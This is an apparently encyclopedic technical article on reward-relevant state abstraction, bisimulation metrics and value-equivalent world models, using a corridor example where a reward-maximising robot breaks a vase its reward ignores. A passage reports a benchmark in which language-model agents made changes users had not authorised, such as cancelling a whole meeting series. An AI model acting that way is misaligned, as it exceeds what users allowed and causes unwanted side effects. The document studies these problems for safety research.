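# Reward-relevant state abstraction and value-equivalent world models in reinforcement learning

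## The agent, its reward and its model of the world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, receives a number, the reward, after each action and learns to choose actions that bring in more reward over time. Engineers use it for game-playing programs, robots and part of the training of language models. An agent's surroundings usually contain far more detail than its task requires, and two families of methods keep only the detail relevant to reward. State abstraction groups situations that the agent can treat alike without losing reward. Value-equivalent world models predict the results of actions only as far as they affect future reward. Both reduce the data and computing power that the agent needs. They also matter for AI safety, because an agent that uses them may ignore damage that the reward doesn't measure.

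### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ (the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$), a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

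One run through the problem produces a string of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their discounted sum:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends, and it favours quick success. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues for another step.

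The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,]$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ answers a slightly narrower question. It is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a\,]$$

The first practical pitfall listed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) is confusing value with reward. A step can yield no reward and still lead to a state of high value.

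What makes these quantities computable is a relation between neighbouring states. The value of a state under the best possible policy, written $V^*$, equals the reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. This is Bellman's equation, and it becomes a method of calculation once one replaces the unknown $V^*$ on the right-hand side with the current guess $V_k$:

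$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big]$$

If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, a computer can start with a value of zero for every state and apply this Bellman update to all states repeatedly. Each sweep shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its former size, so the estimates converge to $V^*$. The term in square brackets then gives the optimal action values, $Q^*(s,a)$, and an optimal policy takes the action with the highest value in each state.

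### Side effects and the broken vase

Nothing in this framework refers to anything outside the reward. A side effect is a change that the agent's actions cause in the world and that its objective does not cover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, a robot that has to move a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way and the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Amodei, Olah and colleagues argued that an objective that concentrates on one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and that an agent optimising it might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. They credited an earlier informal discussion of the problem under the heading "low impact agents". They also gave a reason to expect side effects to be bad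 on average, which is that the current state of the world may already reflect what people want, and a careless change moves away from it.

Current systems have a more mundane form of the problem. The benchmark study *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted changes that the user had not authorised. In one example, a user wants a single meeting cancelled and the agent cancels the whole recurring series. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of them came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting. On clear requests, the figure for successful runs was 4.1%. The benchmark records only whether the agent had permission to make a change, not how much harm the change caused. It also cannot distinguish an agent that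 was unaware of the other meetings from one that knew about them and cancelled them anyway.

### The corridor example

A small delivery problem makes that distinction exact. A robot has to bring a parcel from Start to Goal in a world with five places: Start, Hall, Lobby, Ramp and Goal. A vase in the Hall is either intact or broken, so the problem has ten states. The robot has two actions, left and right. From Start, left leads to the Hall and right leads to the Lobby. Everywhere else, both actions have the same result: the robot moves from Hall to Goal, from Lobby to Ramp, and from Ramp to Goal, and it stays at Goal once there. Entering the Hall breaks the vase, and nothing mends it. The reward is 1 on arriving at Goal and 0 on every other step, including steps on which the robot stays at Goal. The discount factor is 0.9.

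(One of the ten states, the Hall with an intact vase, never occurs in a run that begins at Start. It belongs to the list all the same, since somebody could set the robot down there by hand.)

The short route takes two steps, with rewards 0 and 1, so its return is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The long route, through the Lobby and up the Ramp, takes three steps, with rewards 0, 0 and 1, so its return is $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$. The Bellman update gives the same numbers. If all values start at zero, the first sweep gives the Hall and the Ramp a value of 1, because the next step from either place earns the reward. The second sweep gives the Lobby a value of 0.9, and Start also gets 0.9 by way of the Hall. In the third sweep, going left from Start is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 0.81, and no values change.

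| Place | Best value, vase intact | Best value, vase broken | Action value of left | Action value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Hall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lobby | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ramp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the best policy turns left and breaks the vase, for a gain of 0.09. The gain shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1 (at 0.99 it is about 0.01), but the policy stays the same until the discount factor reaches 1, where the two routes tie. This gain is an example of what Amodei and colleagues call a "tiny advantage".

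A designer who had thought of the vase could fix the problem by subtracting more than 0.09 from the reward when the robot breaks it, and the robot would then take the Ramp. Amodei and colleagues also considered this remedy, but objected that the world contains more things like the vase than a designer can list. Later researchers therefore looked for general impact penalties, which lower the reward for any change to the world.

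The second and third columns of the table are identical. No value in the problem depends on the vase, so a robot that could not tell an intact vase from a broken one would earn just as much reward.

### What the robot's model has to predict

An agent can learn to act well with or without an explicit picture of how its surroundings work. A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience. In Q-learning, a common method of this kind, the agent keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action and, after each step, moves it a little way towards what it has just seen:

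$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. After enough runs in the corridor, the estimate settles at 0.9 for turning left at Start and 0.81 for turning right. The robot then goes left, although it has no record that the Hall lies on the way to the Goal.

A model-based agent learns a model of the environment's transitions and rewards and uses it to choose actions. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) was an influential early design. It combined real experience, a learned model and planning in one loop. Model-free methods may need an enormous number of trials, which is a serious problem when each trial involves a real robot. A model lets the agent make some of its mistakes in simulation.

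With ten states, either kind of agent can keep a table with a row for each state. The table distinguishes intact from broken because its designer gave them separate rows, whether or not the distinction is useful. A robot with a camera can't keep such a table because there are too many possible images. It uses an encoder, a neural network $\phi$ that turns the observation $o$ (or the whole history of observations, if one image does not show enough) into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state $z = \phi(o)$. Training, rather than a designer's choice of rows, determines which distinctions the latent state keeps.

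Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes the latent state from the state of the environment. The environment's state evolves by its own dynamics, regardless of how the agent represents it. The latent state is a summary that the agent constructs from its observations, and it need not match the environment's state one to one. A vase can therefore stand in the Hall and appear in every camera image without being represented in the latent state.

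The Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. A broad definition, close to Zhu's, suits the present question best, in which a world model is whatever part of an agent predicts the consequences of its actions. The vase case depends on what the model predicts, and there are three main choices.

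Some models learn to predict observations. The model predicts the next camera image from the latent state and an action, and training corrects it against the real image. If the robot's camera covers the whole floor, so that the vase is always in view, the next image shows either a vase or shards. The encoder must keep that information, or the prediction will sometimes be wrong. The drawback, described in Murphy's survey, is that a model with limited capacity can use it on the background, which fills most of the picture, and neglect small moving objects that matter for control.

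Other models learn to predict their own next latent state instead of pixels. This target alone has a degenerate solution, because an encoder that maps every image to the same constant makes the next latent state perfectly predictable but useless. Designers therefore add another target, such as reward, or safeguards to the training. In the corridor, an encoder that outputs only the robot's position can meet both the latent-state and reward targets, because the current position and the action determine the next position and the reward. The same roadmap lists "loss of critical details" among the limitations of models that work in a latent space.

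The simplest models learn to predict only reward and value, together with the policy in the case of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. In the corridor, such a model needs to predict the numbers in the table correctly, and these are the same for both conditions of the vase. Ordinary model-free training of a value network places a similar requirement on its encoder, so the same question arises for agents without an explicit world model. Learning this way can also be slow, since rare rewards give the encoder little to learn from.

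*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) proved that an encoder that suffices to predict rewards and observations, and that the agent can update step by step, also suffices to predict rewards and its own next latent state. In an MDP, this second condition corresponds to bisimulation, a strict test of when two states count as the same. The paper also proved that an encoder that meets the second condition suffices for the best action values. The reverse does not hold in general. An encoder that keeps only the robot's place suffices for the best action values, and the robot earns its 0.9 from place alone. Zhu calls such a latent state "control sufficient", meaning that an agent that works from it can do as well as one that works from the full history.

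But the theorem only establishes what an encoder may leave out. An encoder that keeps both the place and the vase also satisfies the leaner conditions, so they do not force training to discard the vase. Two robots could therefore follow the same route and collect the same return, one with a latent state in which the vase breaks and the other with a latent state in which only the robot's place changes. They would look identical to an observer in the Hall, but a designer could compute a penalty for damage only from the first robot's predictions, because the second robot's predictions include no damage.

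## State abstraction: when two situations count as the same

A robot that records only its own location treats a Hall with a vase and a Hall with shards as one situation. The theory of state abstraction gives conditions under which an agent can do this without losing reward. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each state $s$ of the MDP to an abstract state $\phi(s)$. States with the same abstract state form a block, and the agent learns and acts using only the blocks. It applies what it learns in one state to every other state in the block, so it needs less experience and planning time.

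To plan over blocks, the agent needs rewards and transition probabilities for them. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, uses weighted averages. Every state in a block $b$ has a weight $w(s)$, the weights within a block add up to 1, and

$$\bar R(b,a) = \sum_{s \in b} w(s)\, R(s,a), \qquad \bar P(b' \mid b,a) = \sum_{s \in b} w(s) \sum_{s' \in b'} P(s' \mid s,a).$$

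The result is a smaller MDP with its own best policy. The agent can follow that policy in the original problem by looking up the block of each state it reaches. The abstraction loses no reward if this policy earns as much as the best policy of the original problem.

### Five conditions for merging two states

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts previously proposed abstractions into five classes. Each class has a condition that two states must meet to be grouped together.

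The strictest is model irrelevance. Every action must bring the same reward in both states and must lead to each block with the same probability:

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in b} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in b} P(s' \mid s_2,a) \qquad \text{for all actions } a \text{ and blocks } b.$$

The two states can lead to different next states, as long as those next states are alike in the same sense. A relation between states with this property is a bisimulation. Bisimulation metrics measure the distance between two states instead of only whether they are equivalent. Usage varies a little. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* distinguishes bisimulation from model irrelevance and finds that bisimulation can merge more states.

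The next condition, $Q^\pi$-irrelevance, compares only returns:

$$Q^\pi(s_1,a) = Q^\pi(s_2,a) \qquad \text{for all actions } a \text{ and policies } \pi.$$

Two states can have the same value, and so count as the same, even if their rewards arrive at different times. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain reward of 0.9 now has the same value as a certain reward of 1 on the next step. The policies must also act the same way in merged states, because a policy that turned left for a vase and right for shards could give the two states different values.

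$Q^*$-irrelevance drops the demand for all policies and compares action values under the best one:

$$Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a) \qquad \text{for all actions } a.$$

It no longer matters what would happen if the agent blundered later on. The value-equivalent models behind MuZero are relatives of this class.

Under $a^*$-irrelevance, the states in a block must share a best action $a^*$, and that action must be worth the same in each:

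$$Q^*(s_1,a^*) = V^*(s_1) = V^*(s_2) = Q^*(s_2,a^*).$$

The values of the inferior actions can differ. The last condition, $\pi^*$-irrelevance, requires only that states in a block share a best action, so one state may have a hundred times the value of another in the same block.

Li and colleagues proved that each condition implies all the looser ones after it. The table gives the coarsest abstraction of the corridor under each condition, with ties between actions broken in favor of moving left. Each place in the table stands for two states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. The guarantees are the ones that *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, lists for the five classes.

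| Condition | Coarsest blocks in the corridor | Number | Is the best plan over blocks best in the original? | Q-learning over blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model irrelevance | Start; Lobby; Hall and Ramp; Goal | 4 | Always | Finds a best policy |
| $Q^\pi$ | The same | 4 | Always | Finds a best policy |
| $Q^*$ | The same | 4 | Always | Finds a best policy |
| $a^*$ | Start and Lobby; Hall and Ramp; Goal | 3 | Always | Estimates may never settle, but the policy is still best |
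| $\pi^*$ | Everything | 1 | Not always | Can settle on a worse policy |

Hall and Ramp merge under the first condition because the next step from either earns 1 and ends at Goal. The second and third conditions merge no more states, because the robot's choice matters only at Start. Start and Lobby merge under $a^*$ because turning left is a best action in both, with a value of 0.9. Turning left is a best action in every state, so $\pi^*$ puts all ten states in one block.

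The three-block version shows how an abstraction can be wrong about values and still lead to the right choice. With equal weights, the value of turning right in the Start-and-Lobby block is 0.855. This matches neither true value (0.81 at Start and 0.9 in the Lobby), but it is below 0.9, so the robot correctly turns left. If the robot learns this value by Q-learning, its estimate depends on how often it turns right in each place, which changes with its policy. Walsh and colleagues note that the estimates do converge if the policy that collects the experience stays fixed.

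Planning no longer works with a single block. In each state, both actions bring the same reward, so their averages are equal, and there is no other block to go to. Left and right therefore tie, and a planner that happens to pick right loses 0.09. The robot could still follow "always turn left", which remains an optimal policy, but it lacks the information to work that policy out. This is why Walsh and colleagues say that methods that search directly among policies may still succeed.

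*Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) gives a similar example with two actions, whose values are 4 and 7 in one state and 0 and 3 in another. The second action is better by 3 in both states, so merging the states doesn't affect which action is best there. But it hurts the agent one step earlier, when it has to choose which of the two states to enter and can't tell that the first is worth 4 more.

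### Why the vase drops out

Bisimulation, the strictest of the five conditions, already groups together states that differ only in the vase. The procedure for computing the coarsest bisimulation shows why. It starts with all states in one block and splits that block wherever rewards differ. It then splits any block whose states, under the same action, have different probabilities of moving to some block, and repeats this step until nothing splits. The vase never causes a split because it affects neither the rewards nor these probabilities.

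In the corridor, the first round separates the four states in which the next step earns 1 (Hall and Ramp, with the vase intact or broken) from the six in which it earns nothing. The second round divides the six, because both actions lead into the rewarding block from the Lobby, only left does from Start, and neither does from Goal. A third round makes no further splits. States that differ only in whether the vase is broken stay together throughout, because the vase affects neither the reward nor the next block.

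A state abstraction, Abel writes, "determines which changes to the environment count as substantive". In his example of a hiker returning to a tent across a river, reaching the bridge counts and a shift in the clouds doesn't. On the four blocks, the robot's step into the Hall is a move from the Start block to the Hall-and-Ramp block, but the vase breaking doesn't count as a change. The robot can't tell from its current block whether it is in the Hall or on the Ramp, so it can't infer the damage from its position. Only the order of the blocks (Start, then directly Hall-and-Ramp) identifies the short route.

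In general, the coarsest bisimulation keeps the reward and everything that affects it, however indirectly. Suppose a caretaker closes the Ramp whenever the vase is broken, so that a robot on the Ramp stays there for good. The first round separates the Ramp with an intact vase from the Ramp with a broken one, the second round does the same for the Lobby, and the third for Start. The coarsest bisimulation now has five blocks and tracks the vase again, because the vase indicates whether the Ramp is open. One block contains the Goal together with the Lobby and the Ramp after a breakage, because neither a robot that has delivered its parcel nor one that is stuck for good can get any future reward.

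Walsh and colleagues built a small grid world in which the looser conditions drop variables one by one. Its state has four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The agent can raise the colour, for a penalty that depends on the current colour, or raise the counter, for a fixed penalty, but neither action helps it. The $Q^*$ condition keeps the coordinates and the colour, because the colour determines the penalty for raising it. The $a^*$ condition drops the colour, because an optimal agent never raises it. The $\pi^*$ condition keeps only one coordinate, and planning with that abstraction goes wrong. All three drop the counter, which, like the vase, the agent can change without affecting any later reward.

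### Finer abstractions are just as valid

All this describes the coarsest abstraction in each class, but an agent may keep more detail, as Ni and colleagues' conditions on encoders also allow. For example, the corridor has valid bisimulations with ten, eight and five blocks. The first merges no states, the second splits each of the four blocks into an intact and a broken version, and the third has one block for each place.

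The definition doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the coarsest abstraction. Walsh and colleagues note that several of the published methods in their classes don't produce it. The splitting procedure above does find it, but only when the rewards and transitions are fully known. When the conditions allow a tolerance, no efficient method is known even with that knowledge. Abel cites a proof by Even-Dar and Mansour that finding the most compressed abstraction is then NP-hard.

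Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about learned representations. Their training objective favours accurate prediction of future rewards, and a representation with a separate vector for every state could satisfy it perfectly. States merged in their experiments because the latent state was too small to keep them all apart. In one test, it had 80 dimensions for 100 grid cells, and it grouped neighbouring cells.

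Some methods do push towards the coarse end, by putting a price on information. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, chooses abstractions by minimising a sum that, if only states are compressed, has the form

$$I(\bar S; S) + \beta\, \bar\Delta,$$

where $I(\bar S;S)$ measures how much the abstract state reveals about the real one, $\bar\Delta$ is the average distortion that merging causes, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. If distortion is a bisimulation distance, two states that differ only in the vase are at distance zero. Recording the vase would then raise the first term and do nothing for the second, so the minimum leaves it out. Whether an agent drops the vase thus depends on some pressure to economise, such as a small latent state or an explicit charge, in addition to the conditions on merging.

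### Nearly the same

Exact sameness is rare outside tidy examples. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated a random problem with 100 states and found no two with identical optimal action values, so an exact $Q^*$ abstraction could not shrink it. They therefore let two states share a block if their optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the best policy over such blocks, $\pi_\phi$, loses at most

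$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof has three steps. Averaging within blocks adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ to each action value, and because each value depends on later ones, the errors accumulate to at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. When the agent compares two actions, it may overestimate one and underestimate the other by that amount, so a single choice loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, so summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

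A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ on rewards and transition probabilities, the approximate version of model irrelevance, has a much weaker guarantee:

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon\,\big(1 + \gamma(|S|-1)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

It grows with the number of states $|S|$, because small errors in the probability of reaching each block add up over all the blocks.

Even the first bound is loose. No policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.05 at a discount factor of 0.9. In a simulated taxi problem with a discount factor of 0.95, Abel and colleagues could raise the tolerance to 0.025 and shrink the problem with no loss of return, even though the bound at that tolerance equals the maximum possible loss. Above 0.025 the return dropped suddenly, which they attribute to the task, because the agent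 earns nothing once the blocks lack something it needs to reach its goal.

Tolerance also affects features that the reward does include. Suppose the designer of the corridor subtracts 0.1 for breaking the vase. With the vase intact, turning left at Start is now worth 0.8 and turning right 0.81, so the best policy takes the Ramp. With the vase already broken, left is still worth 0.9. The two versions of Start differ by 0.1 in one action value, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows them to merge. With equal weights, left is worth 0.85 in the merged block, and the robot turns left and breaks the vase. Its return falls by only 0.01, well within what the theory permits. The robot would still take the Ramp if the intact version carried more than nine-tenths of the weight. An approximate abstraction can therefore cancel a penalty that an exact one would preserve, and small penalties are the easiest to cancel.

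### What carries over when the reward changes

The first three conditions give the same number of blocks in the corridor, but they differ in ways that matter when an agent has to reuse its abstraction on a new task. Lehnert and Littman compare reward-predictive and value-predictive abstractions. A reward-predictive abstraction keeps enough information to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions. If it maps each state to one of finitely many abstract states, the states it merges are bisimilar. A value-predictive abstraction keeps only enough to predict the values of a particular policy, and for the optimal policy this is $Q^*$-irrelevance.

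Lehnert and Littman tested the abstractions on a simulated combination lock with three dials of five digits each, which makes 125 states. Each action turns one dial by one step. In the training lock, the right dial was broken and spun at random, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for setting both the left and middle dials to 4. The right dial did not affect the reward, so the reward-predictive abstraction could ignore it and reduce the 125 states to 25. They then gave each abstraction, unchanged, to a Q-learning agent on two new locks and averaged the results over 20 runs.

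The first new lock had a different winning combination and its left dial turned the other way, but its right dial still spun at random. The agent with the reward-predictive abstraction learned almost as fast as one with a hand-written rule to ignore the right dial. The agent with the value-predictive abstraction learned more slowly than one with no abstraction and never found the best policy.

On the training lock, left 2 with middle 3 and left 3 with middle 2 are both three turns from the reward, and every action has the same value in both, so the value-predictive abstraction merges them. It fails on the new lock because only the first of these combinations wins there. In a grid-world experiment in the same paper, the value-predictive abstraction similarly merged distant corners that were about equally far from the old goal, and an agent using it could not complete a new navigation task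 within 5,000 steps.

The result reversed on the second new lock, where the middle dial spun at random and the right dial counted towards the combination. The reward-predictive abstraction had discarded the right dial, so the agent that used it did worse than one without any abstraction. Such an abstraction carries over to any new reward that depends only on the information it kept.

A vase penalty that the designer adds after training is a change of the second kind, though its effect is milder in this corridor. If the vase always stands in the Hall at the start of a run, the robot can still learn on its four blocks that turning left at Start incurs the penalty, and take the Ramp. If the vase is sometimes already broken, the robot must treat both cases alike. It then either takes the long way round even when the vase is broken, or breaks an intact vase because the average penalty seems small.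 A penalty for each step on which the vase lies broken is worse still, because none of the four blocks corresponds to the vase being broken.

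## Bisimulation metrics: measuring how different two states are

Two states are either bisimilar or not, so a tiny mismatch in a reward or a transition probability counts as much as a large one. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) illustrates the problem with four states and one action. State $v$ may give a reward, $u$ gives none, and $s$ and $t$ each lead to $v$ with some probability and otherwise to $u$. If $v$ gives no reward, all four states are bisimilar. If $v$ gives any reward, however small, $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar only if they lead to $v$ with exactly the same probability, so they are not bisimilar if the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51. An agent that estimates these probabilities from experience would find almost no states to merge, because two estimates hardly ever agree exactly.

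Ferns and her co-authors therefore replaced the relation with a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and that changes smoothly with the rewards and probabilities. This distance is a pseudometric. As Panangaden (2023) explains in *FOPPS Lectures*, a pseudometric is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, like an ordinary distance, but it allows two different states to be at distance zero.

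### The definition

The distance between states $x$ and $y$ is

$$d(x,y) = \max_a \Big[\, |R(x,a) - R(y,a)| + c\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid x,a),\, P(\cdot \mid y,a)\big) \Big].$$

For each action, the formula adds the difference in immediate reward to the distance $W_d$ between the two distributions of next states, multiplied by a weight $c$ below 1. It then takes the largest result over all actions. The weight $c$ is usually the discount factor $\gamma$. The formula appears in this form in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2006). The 2004 paper also put a weight on the reward difference and required the two weights to add up to at most 1. Weights of $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ only multiply every distance by $1-\gamma$, which is a tenth if $\gamma = 0.9$.

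$W_d$ is the Kantorovich distance, also known as the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance. Suppose an action takes one robot in the corridor to the Ramp or the Lobby, with probability one half each, and takes another robot to the Hall or the Goal, again with one half each. Picture the probability as earth. Half a unit lies on the Ramp and half in the Lobby, and somebody has to move it to the Hall and the Goal. Moving a full unit costs the distance $d$ between the two places. In the corridor, as calculated below, that is 0 from Ramp to Hall, 1 from Ramp to Goal, 1.9 from Lobby to Hall and 0.9 from Lobby to Goal. Sending the Ramp's half to the Hall and the Lobby's half to the Goal costs $0 + 0.45 = 0.45$. The opposite plan costs $0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45$. The Kantorovich distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, here 0.45. In general,

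$$W_d(P,Q) = \min_\lambda \sum_{x',y'} \lambda(x',y')\, d(x',y'),$$

where $\lambda(x',y')$ is the amount moved from $x'$ to $y'$, and the plan has to use up exactly the supply $P$ and fill exactly the demand $Q$.

Total variation is a faster alternative to compute. It compares the two distributions state by state and ignores how alike the states are. The two robots never land in the same place, so total variation puts their distributions as far apart as possible, although Ramp and Hall are bisimilar. Ferns and colleagues tried both on a grid of 25 cells. Total variation was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but at a high discount factor it was of little use for grouping states, because the grid went abruptly from no merging to a single block as the tolerance rose.

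The Kantorovich version gives the awkward pair $s$ and $t$ a suitably small distance. Suppose $u$ and $v$ each always lead back to themselves, and $v$ gives 0.01 more reward per step than $u$. With $c = 0.9$, the distance between $u$ and $v$ is $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$. The next-state distributions of $s$ and $t$ differ by 0.01 of probability, so the Kantorovich distance between them is $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. Multiplying by $c$ gives a distance of 0.0009 between $s$ and $t$.

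### The distances in the corridor

The definition is circular, since $d$ appears on both sides. As with Bellman's equation, we can compute $d$ by repeated sweeps, starting from a distance of zero for every pair of states. The 2006 paper proved that the sweeps converge to the same distances whatever the starting values.

Moves in the corridor are deterministic, so $W_d$ is the distance between the two next states. The first sweep counts only immediate rewards, which puts the Hall and the Ramp, where the next step earns 1, at distance 1 from the other three places. In the second sweep, the distance between Lobby and Ramp rises to $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$, because their next states, Ramp and Goal, are already 1 apart. In the third, the distance between Start and Lobby becomes $0.9 \times 1.9 = 1.71$, because turning right leads from Start to the Lobby and from the Lobby to the Ramp. Turning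 left gives 0 for this pair, and the formula takes the larger value. A fourth sweep changes nothing.

| | Start | Hall or Ramp | Lobby | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.9 | 1.71 | 0.9 |
| Hall or Ramp | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Lobby | 1.71 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Goal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The table leaves out the vase because states that differ only in the vase are bisimilar, so their distance is zero.

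In the variant where the caretaker closes the Ramp after a breakage, the metric measures how much the vase matters. The versions of the Ramp with the vase intact and broken are 1 apart, those of the Lobby 0.9, and those of Start 0.81. The distance is multiplied by 0.9 with each step away from the reward at stake. In the Hall, where the robot no longer needs the Ramp, the distance is still zero. With the Ramp open and a penalty of 0.1 for breaking the vase, the two versions of Start are 0.1 apart, which is small next to the 1.71 between Start and Lobby.

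### What the distance guarantees about value

Ferns and her co-authors proved that, if $c$ is at least $\gamma$,

$$|V^*(x) - V^*(y)| \le d(x,y).$$

The proof runs the Bellman update and the metric's update in parallel, both starting from zero. Suppose that after some number of sweeps, the values of any two states differ by no more than their current distance. In the next sweep, the action values of $x$ and $y$ for a given action differ by at most the reward difference plus $\gamma$ times the difference in expected next value. Moving probability between states can turn $x$'s distribution of next states into $y$'s, and each unit moved changes the expected value by at most the distance it travels, so the expected values differ by no more than the transport cost. The best action may differ between $x$ and $y$, but the gap between two maxima is never larger than the largest gap for a single action.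 So the new values again differ by no more than the new distance.

The bound is exact for some pairs in the corridor. The value difference and the distance are both 1 for Ramp and Goal, and both 0.9 for Start and Goal. The bound is very loose for Lobby and Ramp, which have a distance of 1.9 and a value difference of 0.1. A robot at Ramp earns 1 now, and a robot at Lobby earns 1 a step later. These rewards nearly cancel in the value difference, but the metric adds up the absolute differences at each step. Start and Lobby have equal values but are 1.71 apart, entirely because of what happens if both robots turn right, which has no benefit for a robot at Start.

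So states a small distance apart must have similar values, but states far apart can have similar values too. If an agent groups states within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen state, its values are off by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 2, which is more than any value in the corridor.

### Distances for one policy

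*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) calls this reliance on the worst action "pessimism". In Castro's example, two states each have value $10K$ under the best policy, but the good action is $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. Since the metric compares $a$ only with $a$ and $b$ only with $b$, the distance between them is also $10K$, which can be arbitrarily large. An earlier variant, lax bisimulation, matches actions by their results instead of their labels and gives this pair a distance of zero. It would not help with Start and Lobby, because turning right at Start resembles neither action in the Lobby. Castro adds that pessimism can be useful, for instance when safe behaviour must be guaranteed.

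Castro's own remedy was on-policy bisimulation, which compares only what happens under a given policy $\pi$:

$$d^\pi(x,y) = |R^\pi(x) - R^\pi(y)| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}\big(P^\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, P^\pi(\cdot \mid y)\big).$$

$R^\pi$ and $P^\pi$ are averages over the policy's actions. This distance bounds the difference in $V^\pi$, the value under that policy, but the original metric does not. For example, if a policy turns right at Start when the vase is intact and left when it is broken, the two versions of Start have values of 0.81 and 0.9, although the original distance between them is zero.

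However, the distances now change with the policy. The distance between Start and Lobby is 0 if the robot always turns left, 1.71 if it always turns right, and 0.855 if it tosses a coin. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) count this among the main practical limits of such methods, since the policy changes throughout training and the representation has to keep adjusting to it.

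The on-policy distance can also lose information that the agent may need. In Castro's example, the best policy gets the same reward in both states, so its on-policy distance is zero, but an agent that merges the two states can't choose $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, raised a similar objection with two states in which the policy picks at random between an action that gives a reward of 0 and one that gives a reward of 1. The rewarded action differs between the states, but the average reward is one half in both, and the on-policy distance is zero. They proposed averaging the differences between individual rewards instead of taking the difference between the averages, and letting the weight on the future adapt during training.

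On-policy distances can even separate an intact vase from a broken one, but only if the policy already reacts to the vase. For the policy that turns right only when the vase is intact, the two versions of Start are 1.71 apart. A policy that works from a latent state that omits the vase can't react to it.

### Avoiding the transport problem

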